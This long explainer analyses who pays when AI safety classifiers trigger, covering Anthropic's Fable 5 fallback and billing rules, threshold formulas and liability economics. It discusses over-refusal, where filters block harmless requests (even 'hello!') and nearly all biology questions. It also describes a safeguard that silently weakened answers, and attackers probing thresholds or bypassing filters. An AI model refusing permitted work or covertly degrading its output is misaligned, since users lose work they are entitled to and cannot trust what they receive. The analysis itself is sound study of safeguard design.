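# Who pays when an AI safety mechanism is triggered, and how that shapes its design

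## What a triggered safeguard costs, and why it matters who pays

An AI safety mechanism is a part of an AI product that acts when something looks dangerous. A chatbot's filter may block a request for help with malware, a service may pass a suspicious question to a weaker model, and a driverless car may brake for a shape in the road. Each such event is a trigger. The level of suspicion at which the mechanism acts is its threshold, and a lower threshold means more triggers. Every trigger causes somebody a loss, whether or not the danger was real, and so does every real danger that the mechanism lets through. The company that sets the threshold usually bears only part of either loss. The size of its share affects how sensitive it makes the mechanism and how much it spends on accuracy.

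Four kinds of party can bear the burden. The developer trains the AI model and usually builds its safeguards. The deployer, such as a travel agency with a chatbot on its booking page, builds a product or service on that model. The user makes the request or operates the product. A third party is outside the transaction but is still harmed, like the owner of a server that somebody attacks with a model's help.

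### The bill for one blocked request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for requests about cyberattacks, biology and a few other subjects. These filters are classifiers, smaller automated models that score requests or answers and block those that score above a threshold. The day after the release, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that the filter had fired at the start of nearly every session on Famulare's account, including one in which the only input was "hello!". Each time, the system switched the session to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, which is called a fallback.

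Famulare lost the better model, plus the time it took to work out the cause and write a bug report. Users lose more from other blocks. Developers meter usage in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a block halfway through an answer wastes the tokens already produced. It can also leave another program with half an instruction that it cannot read. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, warns that sending the same request again only brings another refusal, because the offending text is still in the conversation. The user may not be able to find that text. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's own words.

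The deployer bears a different burden. Customers who meet refusals may leave, and someone has to write code to handle blocked requests. Bricken and colleagues explained that programmers using Fable 5 directly could not turn on the fallback for a whole account. They had to enable it in every request, including those generated by a retry button or a secondary agent.

A triggered safeguard affects the developer mostly by creating support work and hurting its reputation. Some testers of Fable 5 scored its refusals as wrong answers, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the model's standing dropped significantly on those tests. Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, but still got the record score with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused.

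All this must be weighed against the harm that a correct trigger prevents. A classifier can err by triggering on something harmless (a false positive) or by failing to trigger on something harmful (a miss). In language models, false positives are also called over-refusal. The number of false positives depends on how "harmless" is defined. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counted only triggers outside the topics the company meant to block, which included much of professional virology. A virologist whose legitimate question was blocked would call that a mistake, but under Anthropic's definition the filter was working as intended. Anthropic had also announced that the filters triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, but, as Claburn pointed out, that figure doesn't show how many of the triggers were wrong.

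### Where the threshold should be, and where a developer puts it

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can detect. Let H be the harm from a miss, counting only harm that a block would have prevented, and let R be the total loss a false positive causes to everyone it affects. H is small if the user can easily get the same help from another model.

Letting the request through has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, since a block does damage only when the request was harmless. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out for classifiers in general, is to pick the option with the lower expected cost. Blocking is therefore worthwhile for everyone taken together when

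p × H > (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to p > R / (R + H).

A developer does not feel all of H or all of R. Call its cost share of the harm a, and its cost share of the false positive b. A developer that looks only at its own losses compares p × aH with (1 − p) × bR, and blocks when

p > bR / (bR + aH).

The two rules can differ widely. Suppose a false positive costs $2 in total and a miss costs $2,000.

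| Whose losses count | Share of harm (a) | Share of false positive (b) | Blocks when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100% | 100% | about 0.1% |
| A developer that fears lawsuits and ignores complaints | 50% | 5% | about 0.01% |
| A developer that fears complaints and is safe from lawsuits | 1% | 50% | about 4.8% |

If a request has a 0.05 percent chance of being harmful, letting it through costs $1 in expectation and blocking it costs about $2, so it should go through. The lawsuit-fearing developer blocks it, because it expects to pay 50 cents if it lets the request through and only 10 cents if it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 1 percent, letting the request through costs $20 in expectation and blocking it costs $1.98, so it should be blocked. The complaint-fearing developer lets it through, because it expects to pay 20 cents for doing so and 99 cents for blocking.

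The developer's threshold depends on a and b only through their ratio. When probabilities are small, it is roughly b/a times the joint threshold. A developer that bears 5 percent of each loss therefore sets the same threshold as one that bears both losses in full.

Someone who sees only a very sensitive filter's false positives cannot tell whether the developer is ignoring losses to users or guarding against a very large harm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A small b would produce such a margin, but so would a very large H with a and b equal. For biology, Anthropic gave the second reason, that misuse could be catastrophic. If a miss cost $10 billion and a false positive $2, the joint threshold would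 be one in five billion, and the filter would block almost anything ambiguous.

A developer can also lose a great deal from a miss that hurts nobody, and this loss is added to aH. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its filters. Anthropic suspended access for every user and restored it on July 1. Its own tests found that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, so a block would have prevented almost no harm. The company still trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic now stood to lose more from a miss, while the loss from blocking harmless requests had not fallen.

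### Accuracy, and why most triggers are false

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A more accurate classifier can reduce both, so the developer also chooses how much to spend on accuracy.

Google DeepMind's tests of filters for its Gemini models illustrate the trade-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some classifiers were probes, small models that monitor the main model's internal activity, and others were full language models prompted to judge the request. The table gives results on long conversations, some of which escalate into an attack while others discuss security harmlessly. The last column assumes an invented base rate of 1 attack per 100 conversations.

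| Classifier | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Triggers that are correct at 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax probe (attention-trained) | 97.3% | 70.5% | about 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 19.7% | about 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 13.1% | about 6% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 68.0% | 6.6% | about 9% |
| AlphaEvolve probe, early variant | 66.8% | 1.6% | about 29% |

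These are five different classifiers, not one classifier at five settings, and the bottom row is weak evidence. The false positive rates in this test differ by multiples of 1.64 points, which implies that it used about 61 harmless conversations, so the 1.6 percent is probably a single wrong trigger. In general, though, the classifiers that catch more attacks also flag more innocent people.

The last column looks bad mainly because attacks are rare, which has little to do with the quality of the classifiers. Even a modest error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false alarms than correct triggers. Of 10,000 conversations at this base rate, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about 86 of the attacks and flag about 1,950 of the harmless conversations. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving AI agents, 8.1 percent of the cases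 were harmful. One monitor detected 95.4 percent of the harmful cases and flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, so 60 percent of its alerts were correct. If only one case in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2 percent of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

Base rates also explain why Kramár and colleagues, in setting their thresholds, gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, although a cyberattack is surely worse than a refused coding question. The weights apply to rates, and there is far more ordinary traffic than harmful traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would choose a ten-to-one weighting if it thought one miss was as bad as a thousand false positives. The false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks got only a twenty-fifth of the weight given to ordinary traffic, and the data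 used to set the threshold contained no such questions. That choice leaves security professionals more exposed to false positives.

Developers can make safeguards more accurate by spending money and effort on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter that refused 0.05 percent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor, and resisted attacks better. Running costs can fall too. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar size could double the cost of serving the first, but Kramár and colleagues used a cheap probe for the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced a lower error rate than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Development still takes work. To narrow Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, consulted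 outside experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks then fell by about 85 percent.

Whether a developer pays for such work depends on the size of a and b, not their ratio. Keep the invented costs of $2 per false positive and $2,000 per miss, and suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful. An upgrade would cut the miss rate from 20 to 10 percent and the false positive rate from 0.4 to 0.1 percent. Per million requests, it would prevent 10 misses, worth $20,000, and about 3,000 false positives, worth $6,000. That makes it worth $26,000 to everyone together, but only $10,300 to the developer that fears lawsuits, $3,200 to the one that fears complaints, and $1,300 to the one that bears 5 percent of each loss, whose threshold was exactly right. If the upgrade costs $5,000 per million requests, only the developer that fears lawsuits will buy it, and even that developer would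 pay at most $300 for an upgrade that only prevented those false positives.

A developer can reduce R more cheaply by making the response to a trigger gentler: a fallback instead of a refusal, or a warning instead of a closed account. A low b also weakens the motive to do this. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyzed a related problem, in which a firm checks applicants for cheating and sometimes accuses honest ones. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations checks little and punishes severely, because checking costs it money and harsher punishment does not. A planner who counted that harm would check more and punish less.

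### If the parties could bargain

All of this assumes that each party must bear its share of the cost. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, the initial split would not affect what people end up doing. His example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbor's crops, where adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that $3 if he keeps the third. The third steer adds $3 to the rancher's costs either way, so the herd is the same size and only the two neighbors' wealth differs.

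Coase also argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal, since protecting the farmer hurts the rancher. A filter's threshold creates the same problem, because reducing misses increases false positives, and both hurt someone.

In the earlier example, the developer who fears lawsuits wrongly blocks a request with a 0.05 percent chance of harm. If users bear the rest of R and third parties bear the rest of H, letting the request through would save users $1.90, cost the developer an extra 40 cents and expose third parties to 50 cents of expected harm. Users could compensate both and still be a dollar better off. With free bargaining they would do so, and the threshold would be at the joint level whatever a and b were.

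Coase did not believe that real bargaining is costless. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, described the costless bargains as a "convenient fiction" meant to expose an error in the economics of the day, and noted that Coase had not set out to state a theorem. Coase's 1960 article lists what a real bargain requires: finding the other party, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. When these steps cost more than the bargain would gain, the initial legal arrangement stays in place. In the example, the gain is one dollar per request. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that costless bargaining also requires perfect knowledge and a costless way to keep freeloaders from enjoying a bargain that others paid for.

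AI filters fall well short of these conditions. Users cannot see the threshold, and sometimes cannot tell that the filter has been triggered. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against people using it to build rival models, and the safeguard weakened its answers without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Even when users can see the trigger, they learn little about where the threshold lies. The developer has a decent reason to keep that private, because an attacker who knew the threshold would aim just below it.

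Safeguards also affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a broad exam-style test and 26 percent of those in a much harder one. A student and a research chemist therefore get very different service from the same threshold. The chemist would pay for a looser filter, but a developer can't simply sell one, because a poisoner would pay for it too and the developer couldn't tell them apart by their willingness to pay. Verified access is an attempt to make such a sale possible by loosening safeguards only for users who prove their identity and purpose.

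Third parties have no say in how strict a filter is. People whose hospital will suffer a cyberattack next year, for example, do not know it yet, and even if they did, each would prefer that someone else bear the burden of a stricter filter.

Bargaining works best between developer and deployer, who already have a contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that negotiates fees with several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. The provider may spend too little on safety, because the fees return to it only part of what its spending is worth to the firms. Making the provider liable changes this less than one might expect, since it can recover the liability through higher fees, which is close to Coase's result. The model leaves out catastrophic harm. It also assumes that extra spending on safety never makes the AI less useful, so it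 bears on the choice of accuracy but not on over-refusal.

### Putting the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

If bargaining will not correct a bad split, the starting split matters. The best-known rule for choosing it comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can avoid it at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Melamed placed this rule within a sequence. When nobody knows whether an activity is worth its costs, the loss should go to the party best placed to weigh its benefits against its costs. For accidents and pollution, that suggests the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody can tell who that is, the loss should go to whoever can most easily pay the right party to act.

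The developer is usually best placed to prevent false positives, because it holds the training data, sets the threshold and sees triggers across all users, whereas each user sees only their own refusal. But sometimes the user or deployer can prevent them more easily. A security professional may be able to prove their role in five minutes with an employer's letter, while a classifier couldn't infer it from the text of a request, however much it was trained. A deployer who never configured the fallback could have prevented a lost session with a few lines of code.

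Deciding who should pay for misses is harder, because several parties can each reduce them and the person who did the harm often can't be made to pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a rule which spares any one of these parties from liability encourages that party to do too little. It also observes that a contract can divide losses between provider and deployer but does nothing for the person harmed. Even careful drafting can't make the developer and the deployer each bear the whole of a single loss, because their shares can't add up to more than one. A warranty, an indemnity (a contractual promise to pay another party's losses from a specified kind of claim) or a rule of product liability can change the shares, but moving more of the loss to one party gives the other less reason to take care.

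### Firms that cannot pay

Assigning the developer a large share of H achieves nothing if the developer could never pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either would take all they have. Such a party takes too little care, and below some level of assets takes none.

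This limits how large *a* can be in the threshold formula. A firm worth $100 million that could contribute to a $10 billion disaster bears at most 1 percent of the harm, whatever the law provides. If it bears the full cost of its false positives, its threshold will be about a hundred times too high. Its reward for preventing misses shrinks in the same proportion, so it also underspends on accuracy. Reputational losses don't remove the limit, because they can't exceed the firm's value either. A wealthy firm can face the same problem if a contract caps its damages or nobody can trace the harm to its model.

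Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less than proper care. Under that rule, proper care removes the firm's liability as well as making an accident less likely, so it is worth paying for even when the firm's assets are somewhat less than the harm.

The firms that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it, because much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's example, that share is seven-tenths of the premium for full cover. Governments can require insurance, or a minimum level of assets, before a firm may operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that both requirements can also shut out small firms whose activity is worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, and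 to reduce it when the insurer cannot. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a filter is running, but checking whether its threshold is sensible would require the developer's own data on misses and false positives.

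## Who is billed when an API request is blocked

The bill is usually the smallest loss that a blocked request causes, but it is the one for which the developer states in writing beforehand who bears it. Deployers mostly reach a model through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. The developer charges by the token, with a higher price for the output the model writes than for the input it reads. When a filter stops a request, someone has to pay for the processing already done. The developer can waive the charge and absorb a small part of R, the total loss from a false positive, or keep the charge, which leaves that part with the customer and earns the developer money from the block.

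### The written rules

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a classifier stops an answer that has already begun, the customer pays for the whole input and for the output up to that point. If the classifier blocks the request before any output, the customer pays for the input in only three categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to make the model reveal its internal reasoning. Blocks before output are free in every other category, including cybersecurity. Every request blocked before output, whether billed or not, counts against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much it may send in a given period.

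Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells filtering as a separate product. A deployer that rents a model through its Bedrock service can add a guardrail, a set of filters it chooses and configures. If the guardrail blocks the user's prompt, the deployer pays for checking the prompt but not for the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the guardrail blocks the model's answer, the deployer pays for checking both the prompt and the answer, and for generating the answer.

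According to *Pricing* from SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, customers still pay the normal price of generation for a request that its system judges to violate the usage guidelines. If the system catches the violation before generation, customers pay a flat penalty of $0.05 per request, but only in the Responses API, one of the ways to call Grok.

| Provider and type of block | Before any output | After output has begun | Retry on another model |
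|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biology, competing models, reasoning extraction | Input at normal rates | Input plus output so far | Blocked attempt plus the retry, less a credit |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity and all other categories | Free | Input plus output so far | The retry, less a credit; the blocked attempt too if it had produced output |
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt check only | Both checks plus the model's input and output | No special rule |
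| SpaceXAI: Grok | $0.05 (Responses API) | Generation at normal rates | No special rule |

### Free in June, billed again in September

Anthropic changed its policy on billing for blocked requests twice in 2026. In September 2025 it told customers that they would pay for output tokens up to the point of refusal. *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes to the API, records that on June 2, 2026 Anthropic stopped charging for requests that it refused without producing any output. Fable 5 came out a week later, with safeguards that Bricken and colleagues called "deliberately conservative." Anthropic expected these safeguards to block some requests by mistake, and Bricken and colleagues presented the free blocks as a way to keep the cost of fallback down for customers.

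The refund lasted less than four months in some categories. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on September 24 that the company was "resuming billing" for requests blocked before any output in the three categories above, on every platform that sells its models.

Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale", and that it chose the three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. Deterrence alone would justify charging for every block, but requiring few false positives limits the charge to categories where Anthropic will rarely bill an innocent user.

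That condition doesn't limit the share of billed blocks that are wrong, which is the number a customer needs to judge whether the charge is fair. The documentation for programmers refers to low volumes of false positives, while the help page for users of Anthropic's own apps, which face the same rules, refers to the lowest false positive rates. Suppose a category receives 10 million harmless requests a month and the filter blocks one in 10,000 of them. That is a low rate and, at 1,000 blocks, arguably a low volume. If the filter also blocks 500 prohibited requests, two-thirds of the billed blocks are wrong. Anthropic gives no figures for either version of the claim.

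The sequence of events does fit its account, though. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in June the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators counted refusals on about 35 percent of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Charging for biology blocks then would have been hard to defend. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August and resumed the charge seven weeks later. Cybersecurity blocks stayed free, and Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates there, even though the model can help with routine tasks. Billing for the competing-models category also came after a period of adjustment. In a June statement that Fortune printed, the company had warned that users might see more false positives while it refined those classifiers.

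### What a retry costs

For long conversations, moving to another model can cost more than the block. A language model needs the whole conversation at every turn, so providers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the price of writing a five-minute cache as 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and the usual price of reading one as 0.1 times. Each model needs its own cache, so a customer who switches models halfway through a conversation pays to write the entire history again.

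Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for customers who retry a blocked request on a second model. The blocked response includes a token (here a string of characters that serves as a voucher). The customer's software sends the token back with the retry, and Anthropic prices the conversation history as if the second model had been used from the start.

Take a conversation of 100,000 tokens on Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, which a filter blocks before any output. The customer retries on Opus 5, whose list price in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) is $5 per million input tokens. Leaving aside the short new message:

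- Writing the history to Opus 5's cache costs 100,000 × $5 × 1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.625.
- Reading it from cache costs 100,000 × $5 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.05.

The credit is worth the difference, 57.5 cents. If the block was for biology, the customer also pays for the failed attempt on Fable 5.1. That adds 2.5 cents if the history was in Fable's cache, because cache reads cost 0.025 times the $10 input price. It adds a dollar if the tokens were new, as when a scientist has just pasted in many papers. The credit doesn't reduce the scientist's bill, because there was no cached history to refund.

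| 100,000 tokens of input, before paying for the answer | Cybersecurity block | Biology block |
|---|---|---|
| History in cache, with the credit | $0.05 | $0.075 |
| History in cache, without the credit | $0.625 | $0.65 |
| Nothing in cache | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The September change barely affects someone in the middle of a long conversation but triples the input cost for someone starting with a large document.

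The credit compensates the customer for the switch, but it does not discount the weaker model. A 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents on Fable 5.1 and 2.5 cents on Opus 5. Reading the 100,000-token history costs 2.5 cents on Fable 5.1 and 5 cents on Opus 5, so the turn costs 7.5 cents on either model. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the same turn costs 6 cents on Fable 5.2, released in November, so the fallback to Opus 5 costs more. Longer answers or shorter histories make Opus relatively cheaper, but a customer in a long conversation who gets the less capable model because of a false positive may well pay more for it.

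Whether customers get the credit depends partly on how the deployer's engineers set up the retry. Anthropic applies it automatically for deployers who use its built-in retry or its software kit. Those who write their own retry must return the voucher within five minutes, from the same organization and workspace, with the prompt unchanged. Anthropic gives no credit for batch requests or for blocks on Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work. The voucher can also be unusable if the model has already used tools that Anthropic runs and the request required a fixed output format. A retry then reruns the completed tools and incurs their charges again. Anthropic advises deployers to show the cost or the error to whoever made the call instead of retrying silently.

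Anthropic also limits repeat charges. After a blocked request falls back to the second model, Anthropic's built-in retry sends the conversation's later turns straight there for about an hour. Otherwise, a biologist whose conversation contained one paragraph that triggers a block would pay for another block at every turn.

### Does the charge deter anyone?

If blocked requests are free, an attacker can send thousands of rewordings of a prohibited request and pay only for those that get through. The attacker also learns something from each refusal about where the threshold is. If blocked requests are charged for, and each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, the attacker should expect to spend about c/s per success.

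Charges for blocked requests are too small to deter someone who seriously intends to make a biological weapon and needs only one success. A 1,000-token attempt on Fable 5.1 costs one cent. If the filter stops 999 attempts in 1,000, the expected price of one dangerous answer is about $10, or about $50 at SpaceXAI's charge of five cents. The rate limit is probably a bigger obstacle, and it applies even when blocked requests are free.

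Charging for blocked requests works much better against people who need many responses. The reasoning-extraction filter exists largely to stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. Someone who wanted 100,000 reasoning traces at the same success rate would need 100 million attempts, and the blocked ones would cost about $1 million. This fits Anthropic's wording about attempts at scale. The argument for charging is much weaker in biology, where a single answer can do the damage.

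The charge also goes to the account holder, who may not be the attacker. If someone probes the model through a travel agency's free chatbot, the agency gets the bill and the attacker pays nothing. This gives the agency a reason to notice and remove such a user, which it may be better placed to do than Anthropic. In October Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a deployer identify the end customer behind each request so that a ban need not apply to the deployer's whole organization. The feature is for enforcement, and the deployer is still billed.

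Among people who pay, a per-token charge falls most heavily on the wrong ones, because a request's length has little to do with its danger. Someone who probes the filter with a one-paragraph request pays about a cent, while a researcher who attaches 100,000 tokens of papers pays a dollar. Under SpaceXAI's flat fee, both pay the same amount, which makes more sense for a penalty. But SpaceXAI applies the fee to every kind of violation without tying it to any measure of accuracy, so it will also collect the fee where its filter is least accurate.

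The share of a flat fee that falls on innocent users depends on how common attacks are. If one conversation in 100 were an attack and each trigger carried the same fee, innocent users would pay about 96 cents of every dollar collected, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in tests by Kramár and colleagues. A deterrent charge makes sense only where most blocked requests are prohibited, so Anthropic is right not to charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, whether or not it should charge for the other categories.

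### What the charge does to the developer

Charging users a fee for blocked requests also changes the developer's incentives, and even a small fee can have a large effect. The fee moves money from the user to the developer, which leaves R unchanged but lowers b, the part of R that the developer bears.

The developer that fears lawsuits and ignores complaints bears 5 percent of a $2 false positive, or 10 cents. A five-cent fee cuts that to 5 cents and halves the developer's threshold, from about 0.01 percent to about 0.005 percent, so it blocks even more when it was already blocking far too much. The developer that fears complaints bears $1 of each false positive, and the same fee lowers its threshold only from about 4.8 to about 4.5 percent. A fee therefore does the most harm when the developer already bears little of the cost of false positives.

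SpaceXAI can bring in more by blocking a short request than by answering it. Grok 4.7 is priced at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer brings in half a cent. If the question is blocked before generation, SpaceXAI charges five cents, ten times as much. Above 25,000 tokens, answering the question brings in more, because the input alone is billed at more than the fee. SpaceXAI would presumably lose more from annoyed customers than it could collect in fees, so this is no reason to think that it blocks requests for the money, but the fee does remove a reason to fix the filter.

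When blocks are free, by contrast, each false positive loses the developer a sale, so a more accurate filter earns it revenue. This incentive is weaker with the fallback, because Anthropic still sells an Opus answer and loses only whatever extra margin Fable would have brought. By charging again in the three categories, Anthropic has removed the incentive where its filters already work best, which is where removing it does the least harm. Anthropic says the list of billed categories may change as it keeps measuring, so if a filter got worse, blocks in its category ought to become free again. But Anthropic does the measuring, and customers see only their own blocks.

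### Who decides what counts as a false positive

Anthropic's narrow definition of a false positive in biology matters more when it affects billing, because Anthropic both bills the customer and decides which blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic intends the filter to block not just virology but also toxicology, drug design and other dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons. When it retrained the filter in August, Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally trigger on dual-use research. A toxicologist studying antidotes can therefore be billed for a request that the filter blocked as Anthropic intended.

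Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 biology requests, of which 50 are for harmless schoolwork, 900 are for legitimate dual-use research and 50 are from people who intend harm. Under Anthropic's definition, only the schoolwork blocks are false positives, which is 5 percent of the total. The share rises to 95 percent if every block on a user who meant no harm counts as a false positive. Only the 5 percent figure supports charging for blocked requests.

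There is a case for Anthropic's definition. Calling blocks on honest virologists errors would suggest that a better classifier could avoid them, but no classifier could do so from the text alone. Anthropic's count is useful for setting the threshold or judging an engineer's work, but it is a poor basis for charging users. The deterrence argument applies to people trying to defeat the safeguards, and an honest toxicologist isn't trying to do that, even if the filter was correct to block the request.

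Verified access for honest researchers would make the charge easier to defend, because a larger share of the remaining blocks would fall on people who deserve them. Anthropic now runs verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity, and teams can apply for adjusted safeguards if the existing ones hinder their legitimate work. Another remedy is to refund the charge when a user successfully disputes a block. Users can report wrong blocks through a feedback button, but the help page doesn't describe a refund.

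Anthropic defines the competing-models category by reference to its commercial terms, which restrict the use of its models to develop rivals. A missed violation therefore harms mainly Anthropic, so its share of the harm, a, is close to 100 percent, while users bear most of the harm from false positives. The threshold formula predicts over-blocking under these conditions, and charging for each block strengthens that tendency. The category's narrow scope limits the damage, because few customers work on the areas Anthropic lists, which are distributed training infrastructure, the design of AI chips and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. For those who do, Anthropic decides whether their work counts as a competing model or an ordinary research project.

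Charging for a blocked request is easiest to justify in cases of reasoning extraction, even though many of the people charged mean no harm. According to Anthropic, these blocks usually come from prompts that tell the model to write out its thinking, for instance in a scratchpad section or a field labeled "reasoning". A deployer may have copied such an instruction from an older product without thinking about it, but can delete it and ask for a short explanation of the answer instead, which Anthropic allows. That makes the deployer the cheapest cost avoider, and a recurring charge on the invoice is a decent way to alert it to the problem. The toxicologist has no equivalent fix, because the words that trigger the block are the subject of the research.

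### Before, during or after the answer

A filter can check the prompt before the model answers, the answer as the model writes it, or the finished text. Later checks have more information to use. A question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous could come from a nurse or a poisoner, and the answer may be standard safety advice either way. But blocking a request later also wastes more computation, and billing rules determine who pays for it.

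Under Anthropic's rules, a cybersecurity false positive on 100,000 new tokens costs the customer nothing if the block comes just before the first word of output and a dollar if it comes just after. The customer can't control the timing, and Anthropic itself expects many blocks in this category. Anthropic therefore earns more from a slow filter than from a fast one. It can fairly reply that it has already begun to deliver what the customer ordered when it blocks a response midway, and that computation costs money. But the rule for midway blocks makes no exception for categories where blocking is inaccurate, so cybersecurity users lose their protection from charges as soon as the answer starts.

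Some customers also pay for text they never see. If the software displays text as it arrives and has the built-in fallback switched on, Opus continues from where Fable stopped, and the customer keeps the text it has paid for. If the software waits for the complete response, Anthropic leaves out Fable's partial answer, has Opus start again and charges for both.

On Bedrock, the deployer makes most of these choices. It decides which filters to apply to prompts and which to answers, and AWS charges only for the filters it selects. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, blocking the prompt rather than the answer saves the deployer 7.5 cents in Opus 5 charges, plus the price of the second check. This gives the deployer some reason to filter prompts more strictly than answers, and a strict prompt filter will turn away the nurse. But the deployer then loses the nurse's business, which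 for most products is worth more than 7.5 cents.

This arrangement comes closer to the joint threshold than the others do, because the party that sets the filter's strength also hears from the customers it refuses and from those it fails to protect. AWS also lets a deployer mask sensitive details in an answer instead of blocking it, so the user still gets part of what the deployer paid for. The arrangement still doesn't fully match the joint threshold, because third parties harmed by a miss are not party to it, on Bedrock or elsewhere. The deployer also controls only the settings. AWS builds the underlying classifiers and updates them automatically, so an update can change the number of false positives without any decision by the deployer. AWS recommends that deployers keep testing their guardrails.

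Buying a guardrail does not replace the developer's own filter. Anthropic's billing rules apply on every platform, so a deployer that runs Fable 5.1 through Bedrock can still be billed when Anthropic's biology classifier blocks a request, however the deployer configures the AWS filter.

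## Claude Fable 5's biology filter: launched broad, narrowed two months later

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, the biology classifier behind some of those charges sent almost every biology request to Opus 4.8, including questions from high-school coursework. In early August, Anthropic replaced it with a version that let most everyday questions through. Until then, people with biology questions had to accept a broad filter so that everyone else could use Fable 5 sooner.

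### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and only selected organizations can use Mythos 5. In April, Anthropic restricted an earlier Mythos model to a small group because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It released Fable 5 less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

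Anthropic's older filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic broadened the filter because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

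Anthropic was unsure how large H, the harm from a miss, might be. In its *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the two models, the company treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. A developer in that position has to average over the possible harms, and a small chance of disaster can dominate the average. If a miss would probably cost $2,000 but has a 1 percent chance of costing $10 billion, H averages about $100 million. If a false positive costs $2, blocking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in 50 million.

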